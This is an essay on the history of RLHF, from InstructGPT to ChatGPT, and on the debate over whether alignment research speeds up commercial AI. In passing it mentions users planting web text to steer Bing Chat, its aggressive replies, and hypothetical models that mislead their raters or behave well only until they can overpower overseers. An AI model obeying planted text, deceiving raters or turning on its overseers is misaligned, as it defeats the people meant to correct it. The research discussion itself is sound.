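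When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in 2022, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike told customers in the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, that the models might be more susceptible to misuse as a by-product of their training. They wrote that the solution was to train models to refuse some instructions, but that doing this reliably was "an important open research problem". In the meantime, OpenAI relied on reviewing customers' applications before launch, filtering unsafe text and monitoring for misuse. Those measures depend on keeping the model behind an API. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that harmful uses would be hard to limit if a developer released such a model openly, but also that keeping control gives the company more power and makes its decisions less transparent.

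### Anthropic's helpful and harmless models

Anthropic published its own RLHF results a month after the InstructGPT paper. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models less capable and large ones more capable, as Askell's prompt had. The large models improved on six of seven standard tests, all except TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

Bai and colleagues found that ordinary conversational RLHF also made models already trained to write Python better at programming, presumably because the models followed instructions better. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers cautioned that this might not carry over to real tasks.

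Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic got these gains without mixing in text from the original training. Model size can't fully explain the difference. Bai and colleagues suggested that large models forget less when they learn something new, but OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model was much larger than any of Anthropic's, and its HellaSwag score still fell without the extra text. The two companies used different data, reward models and training procedures, so a negative alignment tax seems to depend on these as well as on size.

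Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in the finished assistants as well as in the reward models. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies, while those trained for both remained very helpful and did much less harm. Part of the conflict may have arisen because workers in some conversations picked the more harmful reply at each turn, which made the conversations deteriorate. The reward model therefore had many examples of bad behaviour to learn from, but fewer of an assistant handling a difficult request well.

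The researchers also tried rejecting harmful requests without changing the assistant's behaviour. They used a method that detects inputs unlike the model's usual ones, and it could reject most strange and harmful requests with few or no harmful examples to learn from. This would leave the assistant as useful as before for everyone else, but it would miss harmful requests that look ordinary, like the one for the fraudster's letter.

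Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* used RLHF to build a purely helpful assistant and then trained it to be harmless. The laboratory therefore creates a model that will help with almost anything before it makes one that it can sell.

### Drawing out ability and adding it

Lowe and Leike wrote that one way to think of InstructGPT's training was that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to elicit through prompts. They argued that tuning could teach the model little new because it used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. Several of the experiments support their view, but the small size of the tuning run doesn't prove it, since a little training can sometimes teach a model a new skill.

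The clearest support comes from Askell and colleagues' prompt, which consisted of 14 polite conversations and left the model itself unchanged. A large model wrote better code after reading it, so the model must already have had that ability. InstructGPT's behaviour in other languages is further evidence. More than 96% of its tuning data was in English, yet it could often follow instructions in French, which it can only have learned from GPT-3's original training. GPT-3 could also do such tasks, but it needed more careful prompting.

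Tuning made the smallest InstructGPT model better at giving people what they asked for, within the limits of what it could already do. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model judges how an everyday scene would continue, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 54.9% before tuning and 55.2% afterwards. GPT-3 scored 78.1%, but contractors preferred the small model's replies to GPT-3's.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that much of the benefit comes from small changes in behaviour. Bai and colleagues found that during much of RLHF training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. If that holds, a quarter of the drift brings half of the gain. The reward became a less reliable guide to quality later in training, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments.

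The distinction between unlocking an ability and adding one isn't always clear. A model that invents facts half as often has arguably gained a new ability, even if it already had all the relevant knowledge. The case for "unlocking" also depends on tuning being a small part of training. It would be weaker for a model that spent a large share of its training on reinforcement learning, where trial and error could teach it things it had never read.

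For a business, it matters little whether a model's ability is new or only newly accessible. GPT-3's customers had to find wording that would produce what they wanted. Two OpenAI researchers who knew the model well each spent an hour on this, and still got worse replies than InstructGPT gave to plain requests. Contractors judged that the tuned models followed explicit limits, such as a maximum length, more often and used language more suitable for a customer assistant. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reported that OpenAI piloted the models with selected customers before making them the default for everyone. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

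The same reasoning applies to misuse. Skilled, patient people could already get harmful text out of GPT-3, so InstructGPT helped them relatively little. It helped people without that skill or patience more, because they could now simply ask.

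## How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT and the race that followed, 2022 to 2023

InstructGPT reached only the developers who used OpenAI's API. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained in much the same way, on a free public website. It became popular within days, and Google and Microsoft soon responded with investments and products. How far alignment research is to blame for this race depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success and how soon something similar would have happened without RLHF.

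### The launch and the competitive reaction

OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT's launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an early demo". According to reporting quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), the company had decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot and work on tools for particular fields. It changed its mind in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had drawn wide attention to AI. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

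ChatGPT had 100 million users by the end of January 2023, according to an estimate by the bank UBS reported in Discover's *The Year of the AI Conversation*. At first this demand disrupted OpenAI's research. According to Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023), the company moved some of the traffic onto the supercomputer it used for training, while long-term work on its next model, GPT-4, "took a back seat".

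According to *30 листопада 2022* (2026), a retrospective by the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, Google's parent company, Alphabet, declared an internal "code red" and called the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin back to help defend its search business. In February 2023, news came out that Google had invested $300 million in OpenAI's rival Anthropic for a stake of around 10%. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT’s 1-year anniversary* (2023) described the race to compete with ChatGPT as "in full swing" by then.

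Microsoft invested much more. In late January, the headline of Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* credited Altman with building the technology "with billions from Microsoft". OpenAI signed a further multibillion-dollar deal with the company early in 2023. But Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner and had helped build its training supercomputer, so ChatGPT can't explain the whole investment. In February, Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat, a chatbot for its search engine. OpenAI told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that Bing Chat ran on one of OpenAI's next-generation models, which Microsoft had customised for search.

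ChatGPT probably sped up its rivals, given the timing of these moves and the reported alarm at Google. It is harder to say how much RLHF contributed.

### What the builders credited

Heaven interviewed four people who had worked on ChatGPT, and they were puzzled by its success. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said of its popularity that "we don't understand". OpenAI had built ChatGPT by tuning GPT-3.5, an updated version of GPT-3, and Leike said developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from those models on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. It was better at working out what people wanted, and they could correct it by going back and forth.

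Liam Fedus, another of the builders, said the team had used a method similar to InstructGPT's, adjusted the training process a little and added data from conversations, which had "a big positive impact". IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pointed to the product itself at the SXSW festival that year. He said OpenAI had done extra work to make the chatbot more "alive", given it a "super simple" interface and made it free. Altman has since recalled that OpenAI kept urging outside developers to build something like ChatGPT, and built it itself after nobody quite did. OpenAI's own rules had long ruled out many uses of chatbots, which probably discouraged those developers.

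These accounts are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT succeeded because the underlying model suddenly became much more capable. They don't isolate the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI introduced the conversational training, the chat window and free access together. Heaven called RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce". Leike said the team had made the model "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", but he counted the dialogue format and the accessible interface as part of that. OpenAI had been selling InstructGPT to developers since January 2022 without causing nearly as much excitement, so training on human feedback can't have been enough alone.

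RLHF may also have influenced the decision to release ChatGPT. Schulman said the team's biggest concern was the model's tendency to make things up. They went ahead after limited tests suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safer than models already on the market. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that training on human preferences had taught the model to refuse many requests. Nobody has reported whether a version trained only by imitation would have passed the same tests. If it would have failed, RLHF helped to start the race by making the model acceptable to release, even if users would have enjoyed the imitation-only version just as much.

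### The $10 billion estimate

In January 2023, while ChatGPT's audience was still growing, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He also argued that safety researchers' side effects on progress were generally likely to be small, because they were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

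Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He said he had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. He recalled that Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely, because if RLHF mattered that much, commercially minded researchers would already have been working on it.

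Habryka's premise was too strong because, as Christiano pointed out, GPT-3.5 was a better model than GPT-3. Christiano thought other differences mattered much more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, made it much easier to access, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning to train the model to imitate good dialogues. Another commenter thought the hype came mainly from a convenient interface that was "easy to use and free".

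Christiano was willing to blame OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT, and said people could reasonably consider the release "a really destructive decision". But he didn't think the $10 billion investment depended entirely on it. He thought ChatGPT had shown that language models could do more than people believed, and that something else, probably GPT-4, would soon have shown it anyway. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. So he wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. That is a better question, but GPT-4's release date gives only a rough answer, because ChatGPT's success affected both the work on GPT-4 and the attention it received.

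He also objected that Habryka was giving one cause too much credit. The invention of the transformer (the type of neural network behind these models), the founding of OpenAI and decisions by Google's leaders had all influenced AI investment too, and Christiano thought estimates as large as Habryka's would add up to far more than all the variation there was to explain. He later withdrew part of this objection. For independent causes, it is the squares of the effects that add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each account for $10 billion, because

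100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)².

Another commenter gave a different reason why large effects needn't conflict. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each founder's counterfactual effect equals the company's whole impact, and the two effects add up to twice that impact. By the same reasoning, RLHF and the chat window could both have been necessary for ChatGPT's success.

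Christiano asked how much money Habryka thought was going into AI altogether. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this total varied by about 50% between years, and that half of the variation depended on which products took off:

($200 billion to $500 billion) × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion to $125 billion.

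For ChatGPT to be worth $10 billion, it had to account for 8% to 20% of that amount. Habryka found this plausible for the biggest AI product in years. After UBS published its estimate of ChatGPT's users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half, which would make the figure $15 billion.

Others doubted the total. One commenter calculated that for four large companies to invest $50 billion each in 2023, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. This assumed that each worker cost $900,000, with an average salary of $300,000 and another $600,000 spent on equipment. The commenter thought $50 billion was a more accurate figure for all the major companies together. If so, and if Habryka was right about new companies, the total was $150 billion and ChatGPT's $10 billion was nearly 7% of it. Another commenter noted that including chip-makers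 would raise the total again. Much of the disagreement came from people counting different things as AI investment.

### From dollars to weeks

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he was "probably happy" to accept the $10 billion figure. On total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, that was an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring artificial general intelligence one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks.

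He didn't show how he converted percentages to weeks, but a simple calculation gives similar numbers. Two per cent of a 52-week year is about one week, and 5% is about two and a half, so the extra $10 billion would pay for one to two and a half weeks of AI work at the 2023 rate. The time gained should be smaller if progress also depends on things money can't quickly buy, such as experienced researchers, or if spending in later years is much higher.

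Habryka arrived at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, and guessed that each of these dollars sped things up three to five times as much. Applied to Christiano's range, his multiplier gives

(1 to 4 weeks) × (3 to 5) = 3 to 20 weeks.

Habryka's answer is in the upper part of this range because he included a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race. He also thought the extra money would attract more money. He said his uncertainty about the multiplier was huge.

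The two men's estimates for ChatGPT therefore differed by a factor of about four to eight, which is not much for guesses of this kind. They disagreed much more about RLHF. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano was right that imitating good dialogues would have worked about as well, RLHF contributed almost nothing.

An estimate in weeks also leaves out what worried Habryka most, the growing number of competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the laboratories already trying to build general AI, and he expected regulation to be harder once both companies were fully committed. Another commenter expected it to be easier, because very large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and because a sudden series of startling products might make the public want regulation. Bing Chat's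 early behaviour gives some support to Habryka's worry about carelessness. A company that enters a race only a few weeks early can still do much more than a few weeks' worth of harm if it takes more risks for as long as the race lasts.

### Three imperfect comparisons

Ideally, one would measure what RLHF added by comparing two chatbots that differed only in whether they were trained with it. Participants in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had no such pair, so they argued from available products.

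The closest comparison with and without RLHF was between two of OpenAI's models for developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first with supervised learning and the second with a reward model and reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. It announced text-davinci-003 at the same time as ChatGPT and said the new model handled more complex instructions and wrote better long texts. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested "real but modest" gains. A commenter who had worked with these models almost daily for a year agreed, and said the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in several test conversations, but tried ChatGPT on its first day and quickly felt that it was much better at dialogue. These are all impressions, and OpenAI warned that it might have trained different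 models on different data.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that text-davinci-002 also depended on human feedback. OpenAI had people rate a model's outputs, then trained the model to imitate the ones they rated highest. This is supervised learning in form, but it uses feedback much as RLHF does, and the commenters disagreed about whether to call it reinforcement learning. The small gap between the models may therefore show only that one way of using people's ratings works nearly as well as another. It's weak evidence for Christiano's claim that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT without ratings by relying on well-written dialogues. OpenAI's earlier test, in which contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only to imitate examples people had written, is better evidence on that question.

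Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, was a possible counterexample to Habryka's view. It impressed users and seemed to rely on prompts and training on role-playing dialogue. But nobody in the discussion knew how the company had trained its models, and one commenter pointed out that it might have used RLHF to keep the characters consistent.

Habryka's favourite example was Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, from which users drew aggressive replies soon after its launch. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Bing Chat showed what the next best method after RLHF would have produced, and he called the result "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

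One reply was that Microsoft had done the training badly. Bing Chat often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early dialogue model LaMDA did not, although neither had been through RLHF. Habryka thought poor data was a possible but unlikely explanation, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Bing Chat with much worse failures than ChatGPT. Bing Chat could also search the web, and some users planted text online to influence what it found. Because it differed from ChatGPT in underlying model, data and web access, the comparison would be weak evidence about RLHF even if Gwern had guessed correctly.

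Bing Chat drew attention to a model's worst replies, which the other comparisons had missed. Users' impressions and benchmark scores mostly reflect the quality of ordinary replies, but a large company with a reputation to protect also has to worry about the worst ones. One commenter guessed that RLHF improved good replies modestly but did more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids bad replies. This is a stronger argument than Habryka's original claim that RLHF was nearly the only thing that had changed. It also fits Schulman's account, in which the team compared ChatGPT's safety and accuracy with those of older models before releasing it.

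### Whether something else would have done

Within months, researchers had demonstrated better alternatives. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,000 carefully chosen replies, without reinforcement learning or human comparisons. People judged its replies to be as good as those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, or better, 65% of the time. This supports Christiano's argument, but the underlying model came from Meta and was newer than OpenAI's, so the result can't be credited entirely to the training method. The test also mainly measured which replies people liked, and much less how the model behaved when people tried to provoke it.

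*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, kept the human comparisons but removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. On summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat standard RLHF. The researchers derived their method from RLHF's mathematical objective, so it might not exist without the earlier work. By mid-2023, then, a company could probably have made a likeable assistant without reinforcement learning. This doesn't establish whether OpenAI could have done so in November 2022, or would have trusted the result enough to release it.

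Someone else might also have developed RLHF eventually. Christiano said it was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have done this "or something else equally good" anyway. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka added that, apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. No independent group produced an equivalent in the roughly two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That is some evidence for Habryka's view, although companies had less reason to try before anyone had shown how much a good chatbot was worth.

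Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to begin working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times as large. For a few years, then, safety research didn't get much of the help that the early start was supposed to give it. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models.

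### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Long after the exchange, Christiano added a footnote to his post because readers had interpreted it very differently. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days.

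He acknowledged that this was in some sense a big acceleration for one person. But he didn't think that having a public awakening like the one after ChatGPT a week earlier did major harm, and thought it might even be good. Few people were working to reduce the risks from AI in 2018, so losing a week then meant losing little safety work. This assumes that the time between the awakening and powerful AI stays the same. If the investment that follows the awakening also shortens that time, as Habryka expected, the lost weeks come from a period when many more people are working on safety.

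## Whether safety researchers should do work that also improves products, 2022 to 2024

Safety researchers had to decide whether to do more research like the early work on RLHF, whether that work had brought powerful AI closer by days or by months. Between 2022 and 2024 they proposed several rules for choosing projects. The rules conflict on work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as a method that halves the number of answers a language model makes up. Such a method would protect users from false information and help a company sell its model to hospitals and law firms that hadn't trusted it before. InstructGPT came close to this example. It was a commercial product, and in tests by Ouyang and colleagues it made up information about half as often as GPT-3.

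### Christiano's case for solving basic problems first

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his own work partly by arguing that researchers could do little about harder alignment problems, such as a model that learns to mislead the people who rate it, until someone had built the basic solutions. With a working system, researchers can try to produce such a problem, study it and test their theories about it. He thought the safety community was taking weak arguments too seriously and that experiments could correct this.

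Christiano also valued the practical skill that researchers gain by turning a theory into a working system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that people can carry out complicated plans in small steps, and that some of the plans Yudkowsky dismissed were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. If safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI useful, they might do no engineering at all, which would leave them badly prepared to apply their ideas to a real system.

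He also thought it unwise to withhold useful techniques in order to slow AI down. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that paying taxes stays painful and the public opposes new ones. That might keep taxes low, but it's a poor way to reduce the harm they do. The comparison is most persuasive to people who already think that delaying AI achieves little, but someone who expects powerful AI to be catastrophic might gladly accept years of clumsy products to delay it.

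Christiano thought the delay would be small in any case. In an online exchange with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks soon after ChatGPT's release, he guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their side effects completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because their efforts would overlap and progress also depends on computing power. Another participant objected that safety researchers had produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, including RLHF. Christiano answered that where people concerned about safety had sped up AI, they had mostly done so on purpose, especially by training GPT-3.

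He wrote that work on RLHF isn't automatically alignment work or good on balance, and that researchers should be able to explain which important failure a project addresses. He favoured research on failures too rare or too dangerous to train on directly, and on getting models to answer correctly when human supervisors can't judge the answers. He also wanted researchers to create small laboratory versions of the most dangerous behaviour, such as a model that behaves well only until it can overpower its overseers. He conceded that most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF wouldn't be real if training on human evaluations could never work for powerful systems, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it couldn't.

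### Soares's argument about lost time

In 2022, Nate Soares objected to a common argument that research advancing AI capabilities is good on balance if it advances alignment more. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment. He thought most such research did more harm than good, and that researchers who made this argument overlooked the harm because they treated all alignment research as interchangeable.

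In his example, aligning an artificial general intelligence takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces in which every step depends on the one before it. Four people could work on these side by side, but adding more people wouldn't finish them any sooner.

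If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the research. Suppose some researchers complete all 900 person-years of parallel work, which is 90% of the research, but bring the arrival forward by two years. Artificial general intelligence then arrives after 24 years, a year before anyone can finish the rest.

The two lost years decide the outcome because Soares set the arrival date just after the 25-year minimum. If the date were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 10 years away, nobody could have finished anyway. In practice the date is uncertain, so lost time reduces the probability of success. Let T be the number of years until artificial general intelligence would otherwise arrive, and d the number of years lost. If the parallel work gets done either way,

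lost probability of success = P(25 ≤ T < 25 + d).

Suppose the chance of arrival is 3% in each year around that point. Losing two years then lowers the total chance by 6 percentage points. Losing four weeks, the upper end of Christiano's guess for ChatGPT, lowers it by 0.03 × 4/52, or about 0.2 percentage points. Soares's argument is therefore strong against research that brings AI forward by years but much weaker against a single project that brings it forward by days, although many such projects could add up.

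The argument also depends on how much alignment research has to be done in sequence. Soares thought theoretical work did, since progress there often depends on finding the right concepts. He compared it to Einstein's work on general relativity, and suggested that a field might need several generations of researchers, each correcting the framework it had learned from the last. He thought observing how current models behave was closer to work that can be done in parallel, since many people could do it quickly. To the objection that far more researchers would join once dangerous AI was near, he replied that they couldn't make up for the missing years.

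Christiano expected nearly the opposite. He thought the great majority of effective safety work would come when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, because only those systems would show the most important failures. On that view, losing some of the years before such systems exist matters less. Neither man had much evidence, and Soares called his example a toy model.

Soares was more favourable to theory that might also advance capabilities, partly because theorists seemed more likely to keep dangerous results to themselves. One commenter warned that such judgements are easily biased. The benefits of alignment research mostly lie in the future, so people can believe what they like about them, and they will want to believe that their own work is good. This applies to Soares as well as to engineers at AI companies, since his institute specialised in the kind of theory he favoured.

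### Measuring safety against capability

In 2022, Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed another rule with Thomas Woodside and Mantas Mazeika. Under this rule, researchers should measure how much a method improves a safety property and how much it improves general capability, and prefer methods that shift the balance towards safety. They advised more cautious researchers to look for methods with almost no effect on capability.

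One of their examples was software that classifies images and must also detect unusual ones. More accurate classifiers tend to detect them better, so a researcher can make progress on this safety property by building a more accurate one. But extending this trend suggested that even a perfectly accurate classifier would identify the unusual image in a random pair only about 88% of the time. Doing better requires methods designed to detect unusual images, and some of these leave accuracy almost unchanged.

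Learning from human preferences did badly by this standard because people prefer smarter models. If raters reward better summaries and code, training on their ratings makes the model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Woodside instead recommended teaching models about wellbeing, fairness, promises and other ethical matters, since these teach a model less about how to perform ordinary tasks.

They granted that safety has commercial value, because companies are more likely to release systems that people consider safe. They thought this sped up AI far less than direct work on capabilities, and that worrying about every such effect would rule out too much, since even public discussion of AI's dangers draws attention and possibly investment to the field.

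Christiano thought research on honesty would have a larger commercial effect. Models' habit of confidently saying false things was a major obstacle to releasing them, especially for a company like Google, so fixing it could make products much more valuable. Hendrycks answered that he was counting only general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning, not everything that raises a product's value. This keeps his test measurable, but a project can pass it and still intensify commercial racing.

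The two also disagreed about how to weigh the effects. Christiano proposed that the value of a project is roughly

safety progress − X × acceleration of AI,

where X says how much safety progress would make up for one unit of acceleration. Compare a project that produces 1 unit of safety and no acceleration with one that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. The second is worth 10 − X, so it is the better project unless X is greater than 9. Christiano thought it was better. He complained that he had seen no reasonable rough calculation to support the emphasis on capability externalities.

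Hendrycks accepted that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but he didn't trust researchers to calculate it. He thought competition and the rewards for building more powerful models would lead them to exaggerate the benefits, so in practice they should aim for minimal side effects on capabilities. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short LessWrong post, describes how such exaggeration can happen. People who join OpenAI to work on alignment look for a project with a good ratio of safety to acceleration, fail to find one, and settle for a project they can just about defend to their friends. According to the post, RLHF's ratio is too low because RLHF helps much more with the alignment companies need for their products than with preventing a superintelligent AI from killing everyone.

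Weighing benefits against harms can even favour work on capabilities. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes improving language models' reasoning about questions without an answer key, such as those in philosophy. It argues that this ability would help safety research more than capability research. Hendrycks's caution applies strongly here, because the added capability is certain while the advantage for safety is a forecast.

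### What safety benchmarks measured

Two years later, Hendrycks and others tried to replace such arguments with measurements. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether standard safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then found the weighted combination of those scores along which the models differed most:

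capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Here z₁ is a model's score on the first test compared with the other models' scores, and w₁ is the weight of that test. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Next, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always did better on the safety test, and −100% means it always did worse. They considered a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the table, a higher score on each test means a safer model.

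| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Good replies in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against another chatbot (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

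Tests of how much people like a model's replies worked much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could score well on them by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice they called "safetywashing". Some other safety scores were negatively correlated with capability, which shows that some dangers grew as models became more capable.

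These correlations compare different models, so they don't show what a technique does to any one model. Users may vote for a large model because it knows more, whether or not its developer used RLHF. To judge a particular method, researchers would have to measure the same model before and after applying it. Ren and colleagues thought a rule requiring this would be too weak, because researchers had ignored similar rules before. They preferred tests on which more capable models don't automatically score higher, and advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve.

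### Looking further ahead

A method that has no effect on capability today could still make a dangerous system possible later. Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, described research as a game in which players unlock technologies, and each technology makes related ones easier to reach. Some paths lead to a safe superintelligent AI and others to a dangerous one. Some players want profit or knowledge, and some want to reach any superintelligent AI as fast as possible. Steiner called a technology good if getting it without any research effort would improve the chances of reaching a safe system first, given what the other players would do with it. By this definition, whether a technique is good could change from one decade to the next.

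Steiner worried less about techniques that other people want for the same reason alignment researchers do. Companies, for example, use RLHF mostly as its inventors intended. He reasoned that if a method of shaping an AI's motives were clever enough to make a dangerous system possible, it would presumably be clever enough to help build a safe one. Some risk remained, because better alignment makes it more profitable to build larger models and systems that carry out plans in the world.

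He saw a different risk in research on one component of an alignment plan. For example, another developer could use research on keeping models reliable on unfamiliar inputs to extend a model's abilities into new fields, while ignoring the rest of the plan.

Steiner also disputed the idea that safety researchers are too few to matter. He estimated that around 300,000 people worked on AI and 300 on alignment. But ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning in 2022, so one good paper made up a fiftieth of that output. Few of these papers dealt with the kind of robustness a superintelligent system would need, and Steiner roughly guessed that an alignment researcher's contribution to that kind was effectively one among about 10. His guess was about influence on a narrow topic, whereas Christiano was estimating influence on AI progress as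 a whole. Both could be right, in which case a safety researcher would have a large effect on overall progress only where the narrow topic was holding back the rest of the field, as Habryka believed RLHF had been.

Steiner advised people to imagine who else would want their results and what those people could build next. He thought researchers should accept some side effects but sometimes abandon a project that looked harmless on its own. When a reader asked about disagreement over which technologies are dangerous, the reply under *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* was that researchers should take other people's reasons seriously but sometimes go ahead anyway.

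*Safety isn't safety without a social model* also does not list which research areas are safe to advance. It says researchers should work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them, even when the ideas are advances in alignment. This approach covers harms that no benchmark measures, but it is harder to check than Hendrycks's test and leaves more room for wishful thinking.

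### Leaving human feedback to companies

Another proposal was to divide the work between companies and safety researchers. A commenter in an online discussion tentatively argued that companies will develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) themselves, because they need it to make products people will buy. Safety researchers should therefore study the problems it leaves unsolved, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want. Another commenter agreed with this as a general guide, but pointed out that safety researchers might try versions of RLHF that companies wouldn't, such as training a model to make almost no errors.

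The proposal is more convincing for 2022 than for 2017, when most machine-learning researchers still thought the method impractical. One researcher who defended the early work said it had also given more ambitious methods a realistic standard to beat and encouraged laboratories to rely less on automatic rewards, such as points in a game. But the researcher thought safety specialists should no longer spend much time refining plain human feedback, and said most alignment practitioners they had asked agreed.

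Christiano's list of promising projects was close to this view, though he remained enthusiastic about some direct improvements to RLHF, such as having AI systems help human raters. He and his critics disagreed more about the work of 2017 to 2020 than about what safety researchers should do next. The division between safety work and product work is also unstable, because customers may soon pay to solve a problem that RLHF leaves unsolved, and safety researchers working on it would then be improving products again.

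### A method that halves fabricated answers

Under Hendrycks's test, the verdict on a method that reduces fabricated answers depends on how it works. It might teach the model more facts, or it might teach the model to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, so that users can ignore its doubtful answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always claims to be 80% sure. The table compares it with two improved versions. Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. The Brier score, another common measure, is in this simple case

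(confidence − share correct)² + share correct × (1 − share correct).

Lower is better for both.

| Model | Share correct | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Taught more facts | 80% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Taught to recognise doubt | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

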